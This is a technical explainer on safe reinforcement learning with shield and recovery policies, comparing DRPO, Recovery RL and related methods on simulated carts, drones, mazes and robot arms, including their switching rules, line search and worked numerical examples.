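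If the point is at position 4, moving outwards at speed 0.9, and the shield policy has so far learned to brake only at half strength, the point would stop at 5.62. The worst h is then 0.62, so the state appears infeasible. According to the DRC, harder braking lowers the score, so the shield policy learns to brake harder. Once it brakes fully, the point stops at 4.81, the re-fitted score is −0.19, and the state is now feasible.

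When each action has only one possible outcome, an exact improvement of this kind never raises the worst value. DRPO doesn't complete either step, because it makes only a few small updates to the DRC and the policies before moving on.

### The lowest quantile at each step can be the wrong choice

When outcomes are uncertain, a change that improves the risk quantile in one state can worsen it in an earlier state. Suppose that a gust hits the cart in half of all runs, and that β is 0.9. Without a gust, the worst h is −0.15. After a gust, the shield policy can either accept a certain overrun of 0.05 or try to keep the cart within its limit. The attempt succeeds 85% of the time, with a worst h of −0.05, and otherwise the cart overruns by 0.30.

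| Choice after a gust | 90% quantile after the gust | 90% quantile from the start | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the overrun | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Attempt the save | 0.30 | −0.05 | 7.5% |

A β-shield policy accepts the overrun, because 0.05 is lower than 0.30. DRPO's Gaussian approximation leads to the same choice, since it scores the save at 0.16 after the gust. Accepting the overrun gives the higher quantile for the whole trajectory and more than six times as many violations. So choosing the action with the lowest quantile at every step does not, in general, minimise the quantile of the whole trajectory.

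The reason is that a 90% quantile allows failure in 10% of all runs. Runs without a gust never fail, so the runs with a gust could fail up to 20% of the time. In *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017) turn this reasoning into an exact method for summed rewards, which divides the quantile level among the possible next states so that their probability-weighted average equals the original level. In the gust example, the calm runs get a level of 100% and the gusty runs a level of 80%, at which the save has a quantile of −0.05 and is the better choice. The policy then has to keep track of the current level, whereas DRPO's shield policy uses the same β everywhere.

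The tail mean has a similar problem. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent faces the same choice twice. Each time, it can accept a loss of 5 or take a gamble that has a 90% chance of paying 100 and otherwise loses 10. A single gamble averages −10 in its worst 10% of outcomes, so an agent that minimises risk step by step accepts the loss both times, for a total of −10. Gambling twice would average 79 in the worst 10% of runs. (The paper's table gives 7.9, apparently because it omits the division by 0.1.) The paper proves that, for a broad class of risk measures, step-by-step optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best policy. The main exception is the ordinary mean.

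*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls the general problem a lack of time consistency. An action can rank as riskier than an alternative at one moment but not at another, so the best policy depends on what has happened before.

The overrun is not a good choice for a safety device, because it replaces a 15% chance of a violation with a certain one. There is still a case for reassessing risk at each step, because once the gust has hit a cart, the runs without a gust are no longer relevant to that cart.

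### What the convergence proofs cover

Yu and colleagues state that the DRC's update has exactly one solution for a given policy, citing *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017). That paper uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a fixed policy, the update is a contraction in this distance.

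Their proof is for discounted sums, but it extends to DRPO's equation. Replacing each of two numbers with h whenever h is larger never widens the gap between them, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it. Yu, Ma and colleagues prove the single-number version this way. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) still relies on the fixed-policy result for its own cost distributions.

The result does not fully apply to DRPO's training, even when the policy is fixed. DRPO fits the DRC by minimising the KL divergence, but Bellemare and colleagues point out that the update is not a contraction in that measure. DRPO also restricts each updated distribution to a Gaussian, which the proof does not cover.

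The shield policy needs a stronger result, because it changes whenever the DRC changes. Bellemare and colleagues give a small example in which one update makes the largest error 50 times bigger. An agent can take nothing, or it can take a gamble that pays 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. The gamble is better by 0.01 on average, but an error of 0.02 in its estimated value is enough to make the agent take nothing. The predicted outcome one step earlier then changes from the gamble to a certain zero, and the error there is 1.

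In that setting the agent chooses by the mean, and the means converge to their best values even if the distributions do not. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) repeats the warning that this kind of update may have no unique solution. A β-shield policy chooses by a quantile, so it loses the guarantee about the means as well. Yu and colleagues define the minimising update but do not prove that it converges. Convergence would not be enough anyway, because the alternation can settle on the overrun, as it does in the gust example.

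The closest result for the main policy and its multiplier is a theorem by Yu, Ma and colleagues about a method with only one policy. They proved that training reaches a locally optimal policy with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions, the function approximators are smooth, and at least one policy meets the constraints. The critics must also learn faster than the policy, and the policy faster than the multiplier. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that fast critics can settle on the values of the current policy, while a slow multiplier follows the overall trend in which states are feasible.

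Yu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments depart from these assumptions by using continuous states, neural networks and a limited number of updates. They did keep the three speeds apart: in their quadrotor task, the actor's learning rate started at 0.00002 and the multiplier's at 0.0000006. In DRPO, the multiplier's learning rate starts at 0.0003, at least three times the actors' rate. Although the multiplier gets only two updates for every five the actors get, it can move slightly faster than they do at first. Its learning rate later falls to a quarter of theirs, so the intended order holds only towards the end of training.

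### Whose future the critic predicts

Every safety score depends on which policy is assumed to act after the proposed action. In the earlier example at position 4 and speed 0.9, the main policy might brake at half strength while the shield policy brakes fully.

If the critic predicts the main policy's future, the score is about 0.62 and the state looks unrecoverable. *UPPS-RL* (Yang, 2025) defines risk this way for a four-legged robot with a separate recovery policy. The score is a useful early warning that the main policy is heading towards failure. As a training constraint it is restrictive, because a half-trained main policy can stay safe from only a few starting states, and the critic would rule out the rest. The score also goes out of date whenever the main policy changes.

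A critic could instead predict the future of the combined system, in which the main policy acts and the shield policy overrides it when necessary. This gives the most accurate forecast of what will happen, but it is circular because the critic's score determines when the shield overrides, and those overrides change the future that the score is meant to predict. Even changing the threshold would make the critic's predictions out of date.

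DRPO's critic predicts what will happen under the shield policy. The score for the point is about −0.19, so the main policy may continue as long as its next action leaves enough room to brake. The main policy affects this prediction only through its next action, so the rest of the main policy can change without making the DRC wrong.

Yu and colleagues argue that this choice gives the largest feasible set. The shield policy minimises the quantile, so no other policy should have a lower one:

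Z_β(s,a;π_h) ≤ Z_β(s,a;π) for every policy π

where π_h is the shield policy. Any state that is feasible for some other policy would then also be feasible for the shield policy. For the point on the line, this is correct. Full braking makes every outward speed v feasible up to position 5 − v², while half-strength braking allows only 5 − 2v². At speed 1, the limits are 4 and 3.

With quantiles, however, the inequality does not always hold, and Yu and colleagues do not prove it. In the gust example, the starting state is infeasible for the β-shield policy, whose quantile there is 0.05, but feasible for a policy that attempts the save, whose quantile is −0.05. The argument is therefore sound when outcomes are nearly certain, but only a rule of thumb otherwise.

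The larger feasible set raised the return in a test with a simulated car. But the main policy may come to depend on the shield policy to keep the system safe, because the constraint requires only that the shield policy could still save the system after the next action, not that the main policy could.

In theory, if the scores were exact and the main policy met the constraint at every step, it would be safe without the shield, because each permitted action would lead to a state with another permitted action. But reward is often highest at the edge of the feasible set, as it is for the cart, so training moves the main policy there. At the edge, full braking is almost the only permitted action, so the shield must override even a small mistake. The main policy may therefore crash if someone later runs it without the shield.

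The two policies can also work against each other. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot forward and the recovery policy drives it back, so it can get stuck even after both policies have finished training.

### Why the multiplier is not enough

DRPO has a separate constraint for each state, so its multiplier λ(s) has to depend on the state, and a neural network learns this function. The idea comes from *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021).

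In a lost state, no policy can prevent a violation. The quantile stays positive there, so λ(s) grows without limit. This is partly intended, because a very large λ makes the policy ignore reward and keep the violation small. Lost states also do not have to be identified in advance. Yu, Ma and colleagues prove that this approach gives the intended solution as the upper limit on λ goes to infinity. But training with an infinite penalty would break down, so an implementation needs a finite cap, λ_max. Yu and colleagues do not give the value they used for DRPO.

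The cap on λ can be too low when a risky action's quantile is only just above zero. Suppose a risky action adds 2 to the expected return compared with a safe action whose quantile is −0.01. If the risky action's quantile is 0.30, the penalties differ by 0.31λ, and any λ above about 6.5 makes the safe action preferable. If it is 0.01, they differ by only 0.02λ, and λ has to exceed 100. With a cap of 50, the main policy would keep choosing the risky action however long it trained.

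Small quantiles also make λ grow slowly, because the gradient that raises λ(s) is proportional to the quantile. A quantile of 0.01 gives a gradient one-thirtieth as large as a quantile of 0.30. So λ grows most slowly in the states that need the largest multipliers. These states lie at the edge of the feasible set, next to safe states where λ should be near zero, and a neural network tends to smooth over such a sharp change.

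Yu and colleagues blame the cap for the occasional violations they saw when they removed the shield policy. An override doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on whether the quantile is above zero. A quantile of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.30, regardless of the possible gain in reward.

### Training the shield policy beforehand

If both policies learn together, the shield policy is at its worst when the main policy makes the most mistakes. DRPO needs little data in advance beyond the random steps, but it causes real violations early in training. The alternative is to train the shield policy first, which requires either a simulator or a dataset that already contains dangerous situations, like the one Recovery RL uses.

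Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train a safety policy in simulation and then keep it fixed while a second policy learns to reach goals. Their critic also predicts what will happen if the safety policy acts. The simulator can start an episode in any state, including states close to failure, which would be hard to arrange with a real robot. They trained the safety policy for 2 million steps on a cart and pole and 2.5 million on a drone, and the goal-reaching policy for 500,000 and 1 million steps respectively.

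With their best settings for each task, the worst run had 27 mistakes on the cart and 7 on the drone, and some runs had none. Most of the difference between runs came from the safety training. One of the four safety policies for the cart led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a run. When mistakes happened on the cart, the safety policy was already in control, and the critics' estimates had differed widely beforehand. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the policy had too little training in those situations and suggest continuing to train it during the second phase.

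DRPO has an advantage here because its shield policy keeps training on states near those that the main policy visits, including new ones that it reaches as it improves. A fixed safety policy is limited by its earlier training and is affected by any difference between the simulator and the real machine. These experiments took place entirely in simulation, so they do not show how much that difference would matter. It would be sensible to train the shield policy in simulation first and then continue with DRPO's updates, although this gives up the stability of a fixed critic.

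Wang and colleagues also train their recovery policy beforehand, but in two stages. First, a random policy explores while a critic learns to estimate how likely that policy is to cause a violation. The recovery policy then learns to avoid the states and actions that the critic rates as dangerous. The first stage is simple, but because the critic's estimates assume random behaviour, it can rate a situation as dangerous even if a competent recovery policy could handle it easily. The random exploration also causes violations, so it should take place in a simulator or on a robot that can survive them.

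| Method | Whose future the critic predicts | When the safety policy learns | What the safety policy minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | the shield policy's | alongside the main policy | β-quantile of the worst h |
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | the safety policy's | beforehand, then fixed | mean of the worst h, combined with a reward for returning to a safe region |
| Wang and colleagues | a random policy's | beforehand | expected risk, added up over time |

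### Using the quantile only in the switch

As the table shows, a method can measure risk by the tail without training its safety policy on the tail. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues learn a full distribution with quantile regression, and their switch uses the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, but they train the safety policy on the mean. They fix the weight on the constraint at 100 because a varying weight made training too unstable.

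The two criteria can favour different actions. Suppose one action has a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and another has a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A safety policy trained on the mean would choose the first. But at two standard deviations above the mean, the first has a quantile of 0, which is barely acceptable under the switch's criterion, while the second has a much safer quantile of −0.11. The criteria disagree less as the model improves and the standard deviations fall.

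Training on the mean also has the problem with step-by-step choices, because the certificate is a maximum. Suppose that h is −0.05 now and that the next step offers two options. With the first, the worst later value is −0.05. With the second, it is −0.30 or 0.10 with equal probability. The policy chooses the second because its mean is lower, at −0.10. But the worst value counted from now includes the present −0.05, so it is −0.05 with the first option and either −0.05 or 0.10 with the second, which averages 0.025. The first option was therefore better. A quantile handles the maximum correctly but goes wrong when combining several possible next states, while the mean combines them correctly but mishandles the maximum.

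The probability of ever violating the constraint has neither weakness. While the present state is safe, this probability is the average of the probabilities in the possible next states, so the best choice at each step is also the best choice overall. RECREG trains its backup policy to minimise this probability, which does not reflect how large a violation is.

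## Combining the two policies at each step

At each step, DRPO has the main policy's proposal a and the shield policy's action a_h, and it can execute only one action. During training it uses a hard switch:

execute a if Z_β(s,a) ≤ 0, otherwise execute a_h

The quantile Z_β(s,a) assumes that the shield policy acts after a. The rule never tests the shield policy's own action, a_h. If a_h also has a positive quantile, the system must still act, and a_h is the best guess at the least dangerous option.

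The switch depends only on whether the quantile is above zero, not on how far above. Suppose the action is a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration), the shield policy chooses −1, and the quantile in the present state is −0.10 + 0.20·action. A proposed action of 0.49 has a quantile of −0.002 and goes ahead. A proposed action of 0.51 has a quantile of +0.002, so the system brakes as hard as it can, even though accelerating slightly less would have been enough. Yu and colleagues recognise that switching straight to a_h gives up reward, and they replace the hard switch with a line search when they evaluate a policy.

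### The line search

The line search tries blends of the two actions:

a_k = k·a + (1 − k)·a_h

Here k takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so k = 1 is the main policy's proposal and k = 0 is the shield policy's action. The aim is to execute the blend closest to the proposal that still has an acceptable quantile. If the proposal is 1 in the example above, some of the blends are:

| k | Blended action | Quantile |
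|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The largest safe k is 0.7, so the system executes 0.4, a gentle acceleration, whereas the hard switch would have braked fully. The correction is also smaller when the proposed action is less unsafe. For example, a proposal of 0.6, which is only just unsafe, becomes 0.44.

The exact limit in this example is an action of 0.5, so the grid search misses it by 0.1. Yu and colleagues found ten steps sufficient for their tasks, although they partly blame the coarse search for returns that are sometimes slightly below those of other methods. The search adds little computation because the critic has already scored the proposal and a_h is the fallback in any case, so only nine new blends need scoring.

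The line search leaves a thinner safety margin than the hard switch. The hard switch executes an action with a quantile of −0.30, while the line search stops near zero by design, at −0.02. If the critic underestimates the quantile by 0.05, the hard switch's action is still safe but the line search's is not. The discount in the reachability equation makes this worse, because it can give a small future violation a score just below zero. A designer could require a quantile of −0.05 or less, which in the example gives k = 0.6, an action of 0.2 and a quantile of −0.06.

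Yu and colleagues do not explain why they use the line search only in evaluation, but its thin margin is a plausible reason. The critic is least accurate early in training, and full braking leaves more room for its errors. Because of this choice, their counts of training violations apply to the hard switch and their evaluation results apply to the line search.

### An error in the formula

The formula in the 2022 preprint does not match the surrounding text. It sets k to the smallest value on the grid for which the blend has a quantile below zero. In the example, k = 0 meets this condition, with a quantile of −0.30, so the formula returns the shield policy's action. The same happens whenever a_h is safe, so the search is pointless in almost every case where it could help.

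The stated aim is to choose the nearest safe action and so lose less reward, which requires the largest safe k. Yu and colleagues may have swapped the two actions when writing down the blend, since the smallest k would be correct if k multiplied a_h instead of a. Their experiments probably used the intended version, because the coarseness of the grid affected the return, which could hardly have happened if k = 0 had been chosen nearly every time.

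Yu and colleagues published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Automation Science and Engineering* in 2024, and the GitHub account ManUtdMoon lists the official code. Anyone reimplementing the method should compare the preprint's formula with the journal version and the code, and should use the largest safe k regardless of what the comparison shows.

### Steering left or right

In the braking example, every blend of two acceptable actions is also acceptable, because the quantile rises steadily with the action. More generally, this holds whenever the set of acceptable actions is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members.

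Averaging two policies' actions without checking the result is unsafe, because the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. Suppose a robot is driving towards a post, with steering actions from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right) and a risk quantile of 0.3 − 0.5·|action|. Steering hard in either direction misses the post and has a quantile of −0.2. An equal blend of the two is 0, which drives the robot straight into the post and has a quantile of 0.3.

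DRPO checks each blend, so with an accurate critic it would reject the middle ones, but it may still miss a better action. Suppose the main policy steers right at 0.5, which is not quite enough (its quantile is 0.05), and the shield policy steers hard left. The largest safe k is 0.2, which gives an action of −0.7. The robot swings to the other side of the post, although steering right at just over 0.6 would have cleared it. The search cannot find that action because the action does not lie between those of the two policies.

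If a car's proposed action is unsafe only because of its speed, the line search also changes the steering, because it applies the same k to the whole action. A full projection, which finds the nearest safe action in any direction, would leave the steering unchanged, but it is harder to compute.

Testing many blends also gives a noisy critic more chances to be wrong. If nine blends are all unsafe and the critic independently misjudges each with 5% probability, there is a 37% chance that at least one passes. The real figure should be lower, because a neural network tends to make similar errors on similar actions.

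The hard switch avoids blending the two policies' actions within a step, but alternating between the policies can have the same effect over several steps. For example, the main policy steers right, the shield policy steers left at the next step, the main policy's next proposal is accepted, and on average the robot goes straight ahead. If the critic were exact, the shield policy could still avoid the danger after each accepted proposal. But a learned critic can make errors, and repeated switching keeps the system close to the limit of what the shield policy can handle. It would be better for the shield policy to stay in control until the danger has passed.

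### Two thresholds and a memory

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues built a switch that can do this for their pretrained, frozen safety policy.

The switch between the two policies measures risk mainly as recovery time. The safety policy earns a reward of 1 for every step in a comfortable region, such as states where a pole is nearly upright and nearly motionless, and 0 elsewhere. If it reaches that region after T steps and stays there, its discounted return is γᵀ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 100 for T = 0, 74 for T = 30 and 49 for T = 70, so a predicted return can be converted into a predicted recovery time T. The critics learn a distribution of returns, and the risk score is the average recovery time in the slowest 10% of cases.

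A second set of critics predicts the worst future value of h, as in DRPO. If the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes is above −0.1, the switch sets the risk score to the maximum episode length, 500 steps.

A flag records who is in control, and the switch updates it at each step:

1. If the safety policy is in control, it hands back when the main policy's proposal scores no more than the lower threshold.
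2. If the safety policy's own action scores above the upper threshold, the safety policy takes or keeps control, whatever the first rule gave.

With an upper threshold of 70 and a lower one of 30, an episode might go like this:

| Step | Score of the safety policy's action | Score of the main policy's proposal | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | main policy |
| 2 | 62 | 71 | main policy |
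| 3 | 74 | 80 | safety policy |
| 4 | 55 | 60 | safety policy |
| 5 | 26 | 28 | main policy |

At step 4 both actions score below 70, but the safety policy stays in control because the proposed action's score has not yet fallen to 30. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

Step 2 shows a weakness in the takeover test, which depends only on the safety policy's action. The main policy's proposal scores 71, but the main policy keeps control, and it would do so even if the proposal scored 500. DRPO instead tests the proposal at every step. The switch can detect a bad proposal only through its effect on the next state, so the upper threshold has to leave enough room for one bad action.

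The two tests apply to different actions, so even with equal thresholds, the choice of policy can depend on which one was already in control. For example, if both thresholds are 30, and the safety policy's action scores 25 and the proposed action scores 35, whichever policy was in control stays in control.

### Results on the cart and the drone

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart and pole and on a model of the Skydio X2 drone. The cart has to stay within 2.4 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.41 radians (about 23 degrees) of upright, while the main policy tries to bring the cart within 5 centimetres of a random target. The drone has to stay inside a box 6 metres wide and 3 metres high, tilt no more than 30 degrees, and come within 25 centimetres of its targets. Both machines are unstable and fail if they act randomly or do almost nothing, so a shield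 cannot simply stop them.

The method was compared with an unshielded agent that uses the same kind of goal learning. This agent combines soft actor-critic with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up.

| | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Different safety policies | 4 | 3 |
| Steps per run | 500,000 | 1 million |
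| Most mistakes in any run | 27 | 7 |
| Goals reached | about 70%, against 98% unshielded | almost the same as unshielded, but more variable |

Episodes last 500 steps unless a mistake ends them sooner, so the worst cart run had a mistake in at most 2.7% of its episodes and the worst drone run in at most 0.35%. The unshielded agents made far more mistakes. Three runs share each safety policy, so the runs are somewhat weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be.

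Much of the lost performance on the cart comes from targets near the ends of the track. The constraint function is −1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the limit, so the −0.1 margin corresponds to a position of 2.16 metres, which is where the furthest targets lie. The safety policy tends to take over before the cart gets there. In a separate test that varied the cart's starting position, the safety policy overrode the main policy most of the time when the cart started too close to the limit.

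The thresholds had a large effect on the cart:

| Upper and lower threshold, in steps | Mistakes | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | none in any run | very few |
| 70 and 70 | far too many | more |
| 70 and 30 | few | the best compromise |

The method can achieve better safety than the figure of 27, but Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues accepted that figure to keep the main policy useful. They chose the wide gap because they trusted the safety policy more than the main policy.

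On the drone, the result was the opposite. They tried thresholds of 10 and 10, 20 and 20, and 20 and 10, and found that equal thresholds were the safest, while the gap made the system much less stable. They do not explain the difference, and three safety policies are too few to show how general it is. But the result shows that hysteresis does not always help, so a designer has to tune the thresholds for each machine or let them adapt.

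On the cart, using the prediction of the worst h both to train the safety policy and in the switch gave the fewest mistakes and the most goals. On the drone, using it only in the switch gave the fewest mistakes, with at most 7 against 10, but using it in both places gave clearly more goals.

In preliminary experiments on the cart, a switch based only on the worst h, without the recovery time, performed catastrophically. This version is the closest to DRPO's switch, although DRPO differs in other ways, most importantly because its shield policy continues to learn. One possible cause of the failure is the discount, which can let large present margins mask distant violations. The margins are large here because h is −1 in the middle of the track. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues do not test this explanation.

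### Mistakes after the takeover

In the cart runs with thresholds of 70 and 30, the safety policy was already in control when each mistake occurred. The switch had detected the danger, but too late for this safety policy to recover.

These failures could mean either that the switch should have acted earlier or that a better safety policy could have saved the system from the same state. The runs with thresholds of 30 support the first explanation, because earlier takeovers prevented every mistake. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues prefer the second, because earlier takeovers also prevent the main policy from reaching its goals. Their main evidence is that the critics disagreed before a typical failure, a sign of too little training in such states. The disagreement also rose and fell as control switched between the policies, because the main policy pulls the cart towards states that the safety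 policy would not visit on its own.

The two readings are compatible. A low threshold keeps the cart in familiar states, where the safety policy performs well, while a high threshold means relying on that policy in states where it has had little training.

Averaging several critics can also hide a high prediction from one of them. Suppose that five critics predict recovery times of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 140 steps in the slowest 10% of cases. Their average is 50, well below the threshold of 70, so the main policy keeps control. But the critics disagree so much that at least one must be badly wrong, and nobody knows which. Adding one standard deviation (45 steps) to the average gives a score of 95, so the shield policy takes over. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose including disagreement in the switch, but they did not test this.

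### Correcting before taking over

A switch can also handle small problems with a small correction and reserve the takeover for emergencies. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) do this for a frozen main policy, such as a supplier's controller that the user cannot retrain.

Their critic makes two predictions for each action. One is the risk of a collision. The other is a running cost that rises earlier, when the robot is near an obstacle and moving towards it. The critic learns first from recorded data that deliberately include collisions, because a competent main policy would provide too few examples. At each step, the guard then works as follows:

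1. If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, the main policy's action goes ahead.
2. If the robot is moving towards it, is already very close and has a high collision risk, a recovery policy takes over.
3. Otherwise, the guard looks for a correction if the collision risk is high, if it is moderate and the running cost is high, or if the critic's two networks disagree.
4. The guard samples actions close to the proposal, keeps those with a lower collision risk, and improves the best of them with a few gradient steps.
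5. It executes the result only if this lowers the predicted collision risk by a set minimum. If not, the original action goes ahead.

This search covers all directions around the proposal, so in the example with the post it could find the slightly sharper right turn that DRPO's line search misses. But it is slower, and Chen and Nan call it the main bottleneck for real-time use. The last rule is also more permissive than DRPO's. When DRPO finds no safe blend, the natural fallback is the shield policy's action, whereas this guard executes the proposal it has just flagged as risky, unless the robot is close enough for the recovery policy to take over. A correction only has to be safer than the proposal, so it may still be unsafe.

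Chen and Nan tested the guard in four simulated tasks:

| Task | Episodes with a collision, without and with the guard | Task success, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% and 29.0% | 94.0% and 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% and 41.3% | 82.0% and 81.3% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 70% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Robot arm carrying an object over a wall | 94.0% and 13.3% | 90.0% and 95.3% |

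Task success did not fall much, and in the last task it increased, because without the guard the arm sometimes got stuck against the wall until time ran out. The result for reaching past an obstacle is not entirely clear, because Chen and Nan count any distance of 2 centimetres or less as a collision, yet report no collisions and an average closest distance of 1.3 centimetres. Both can be true only if they measured distance differently for the two figures.

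Ablation experiments removed one layer at a time to test whether the grading itself helps. In a separate set of medium-maze runs, 62.3% of episodes had a collision without the guard, 46.3% with corrections alone, 41.7% with takeovers alone and 30.7% with both. In the large maze, the collision rate was 46.3% with corrections alone, 51.0% with takeovers alone and 40.3% with both. In the wall task, adding corrections to takeovers cut the share of time in collision from 3.3% to 0.5% without reducing task success. It also cut the number of steps under the recovery policy from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode, which suggests that early corrections prevented some emergencies.

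Chen and Nan also ran Recovery RL, which takes over fully at a single threshold. In the wall task, its original threshold of 0.5 kept collisions down to 6% of episodes, but the arm never completed the task. At 0.8, the arm succeeded 92% of the time but collided in 97.3% of episodes, slightly more often than with no protection. Most of the difference between Recovery RL and Chen and Nan's guard comes from their recovery policies rather than from graded intervention, since the arm still completed the task 95.3% of the time when the guard used only takeovers. The guard's recovery policy adds a limited change to the proposed action, so the arm keeps some of its progress, while Recovery RL replaces the action completely.

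The maze results also show that a learned guard is not always necessary. The dynamic window approach, a hand-designed method that simulates a few short movements and picks a clear one, collided in 39.0% of episodes in the medium maze and 50.3% in the large one. Those rates are worse than the guard's, but the method had fewer total collisions in both mazes.

The evidence for the arms comes from one training run per method, so the difference between 3.3% and 0.5% could be partly due to luck. The simulator also supplied exact distances to the obstacles, which a real robot would have to estimate.

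Chen and Nan point out a further problem for any guard that keeps learning while it intervenes. When an intervention prevents a collision, the new data contain a dangerous state followed by a safe outcome. Unless the critic separates the danger of the state from the effect of the intervention, it can gradually learn to rate the state as harmless, and the guard then stops intervening where it is needed most.

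## What the main policy should learn from an overridden action

After an override, the reward and next state result from the action the system executed, not the one the main policy proposed. The algorithm can store either action with them in the training data. In one set of experiments, that choice largely determined whether the main policy learned its task at all.

Suppose the cart is near the end of its track and has three options. A firm push to the right triggers an override, and the shield brakes instead. Coasting and braking both pass the check. The reward critic has accurate estimates for these two, 59 for coasting and 58 for braking. It has no data on a firm push in this state, but pushing right has led to high rewards elsewhere on the track, so its estimate for the push is 62. The main policy therefore proposes the push.

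Storing the action the cart actually took, braking, and the reward it received improves the estimate for braking but leaves the estimate for the push at 62. The main policy therefore keeps proposing the push, and the shield keeps overriding it. This can continue for the whole of training, during which the cart stays safe but never coasts.

The table shows where the estimates end up under five rules:

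| What the algorithm learns from | Push | Coast | Brake | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executed action | 62 | 59 | 58 | push |
| The proposed action, as if the cart had executed it | 58 | 59 | 58 | coast |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 5 | 53 | 59 | 58 | coast |
| Both the executed action and the penalised proposal | 53 | 59 | 58 | coast |
| The proposed action, with its value set to zero | 0 | 59 | 58 | coast |

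Storing the proposed action as if it had been executed is called relabelling. It works here because coasting is better than what the shield does. If coasting were worth only 57, pushing and braking would both be worth 58, and the main policy would have no reason to brake rather than push. That makes no difference while the shield is running, but without the shield the cart would crash.

A penalty breaks the tie, but it also changes the task. If a noisy safety critic wrongly overrides one action in five near the end of the track, a penalty of 5 reduces the reward there by an average of 1 per step. Before the penalty, the cart earns at most 0.81 per step, so the main policy would learn to avoid the most rewarding part of the track.

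### How Recovery RL works

Recovery RL, the 2020 method with a learned backup policy, uses relabelling. Its safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation:

Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′,a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the combined system takes there. The backup policy takes over when the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, ε_risk.

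The discount γ_risk controls how far ahead the critic can detect danger, because a violation that is certain to happen in k steps scores γ_risk^k. In one maze task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, so such a violation triggers an override when it is two steps away (0.25) but not three (0.125). With their settings for the other tasks, the furthest such violation that triggers an override is between three and eight steps away. A higher discount gives earlier warnings, but when they raised it too far, the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

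The backup policy chooses actions that lower this estimate. In the model-free version, it is a neural network trained directly against the critic. The model-based version learns to predict the next state, simulates many short action sequences, and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total risk.

Before the main policy starts to learn, the critic and the backup policy train on recorded examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. After this pretraining, each step goes as follows:

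1. The main policy proposes an action, and the critic scores it.
2. The system executes the proposal, or the backup policy's action if the score is too high.
3. The algorithm stores the outcome twice. The main policy's data pair it with the proposed action, and the safety data pair it with the executed action.
4. The main policy trains on its own data, while the critic and the backup policy train on the safety data.

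The safety data have to record the executed action. If the critic also learned from relabelled data, it would associate the firm push with the harmless result of braking, rate the push as safe, and allow it.

Relabelling treats the backup policy as part of the environment. For the main policy, proposing a forbidden push has the same effect as braking. Standard reinforcement learning theory would apply if this altered environment stayed the same. But the critic and the backup policy keep learning, so the effect of a proposed action can change even within an episode, and Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to analyse.

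### The Recovery RL experiments

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. Three involve moving a point around obstacles or through a maze, and a fourth is a maze that the agent sees only as images. In the other two, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, and in one of these another arm moves in and out of the workspace. Every violation ends the episode.

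The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five earlier methods that make a single policy balance reward and safety, and with an agent that ignored safety. Each method's score was the number of successes during training divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each count to avoid division by zero. Averaged over ten runs per task, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method.

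The ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. A method with 300 successes and no violations scores 301, but two violations would reduce that to about 100. The separate counts of successes and violations are better evidence. Recovery RL matched or beat the success rate of the next best method in every task except the one with the moving arm, and it was among the safest methods in all six.

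The counts also leave out the violations in the pretraining data, which included 363 violating states in 20,000 transitions for the basic block task and 3,466 in 20,000 for the image maze. The comparison is still mostly fair, because every method with a safety critic received the same data. But a robot that had to collect this data itself would suffer much of the damage before the count began.

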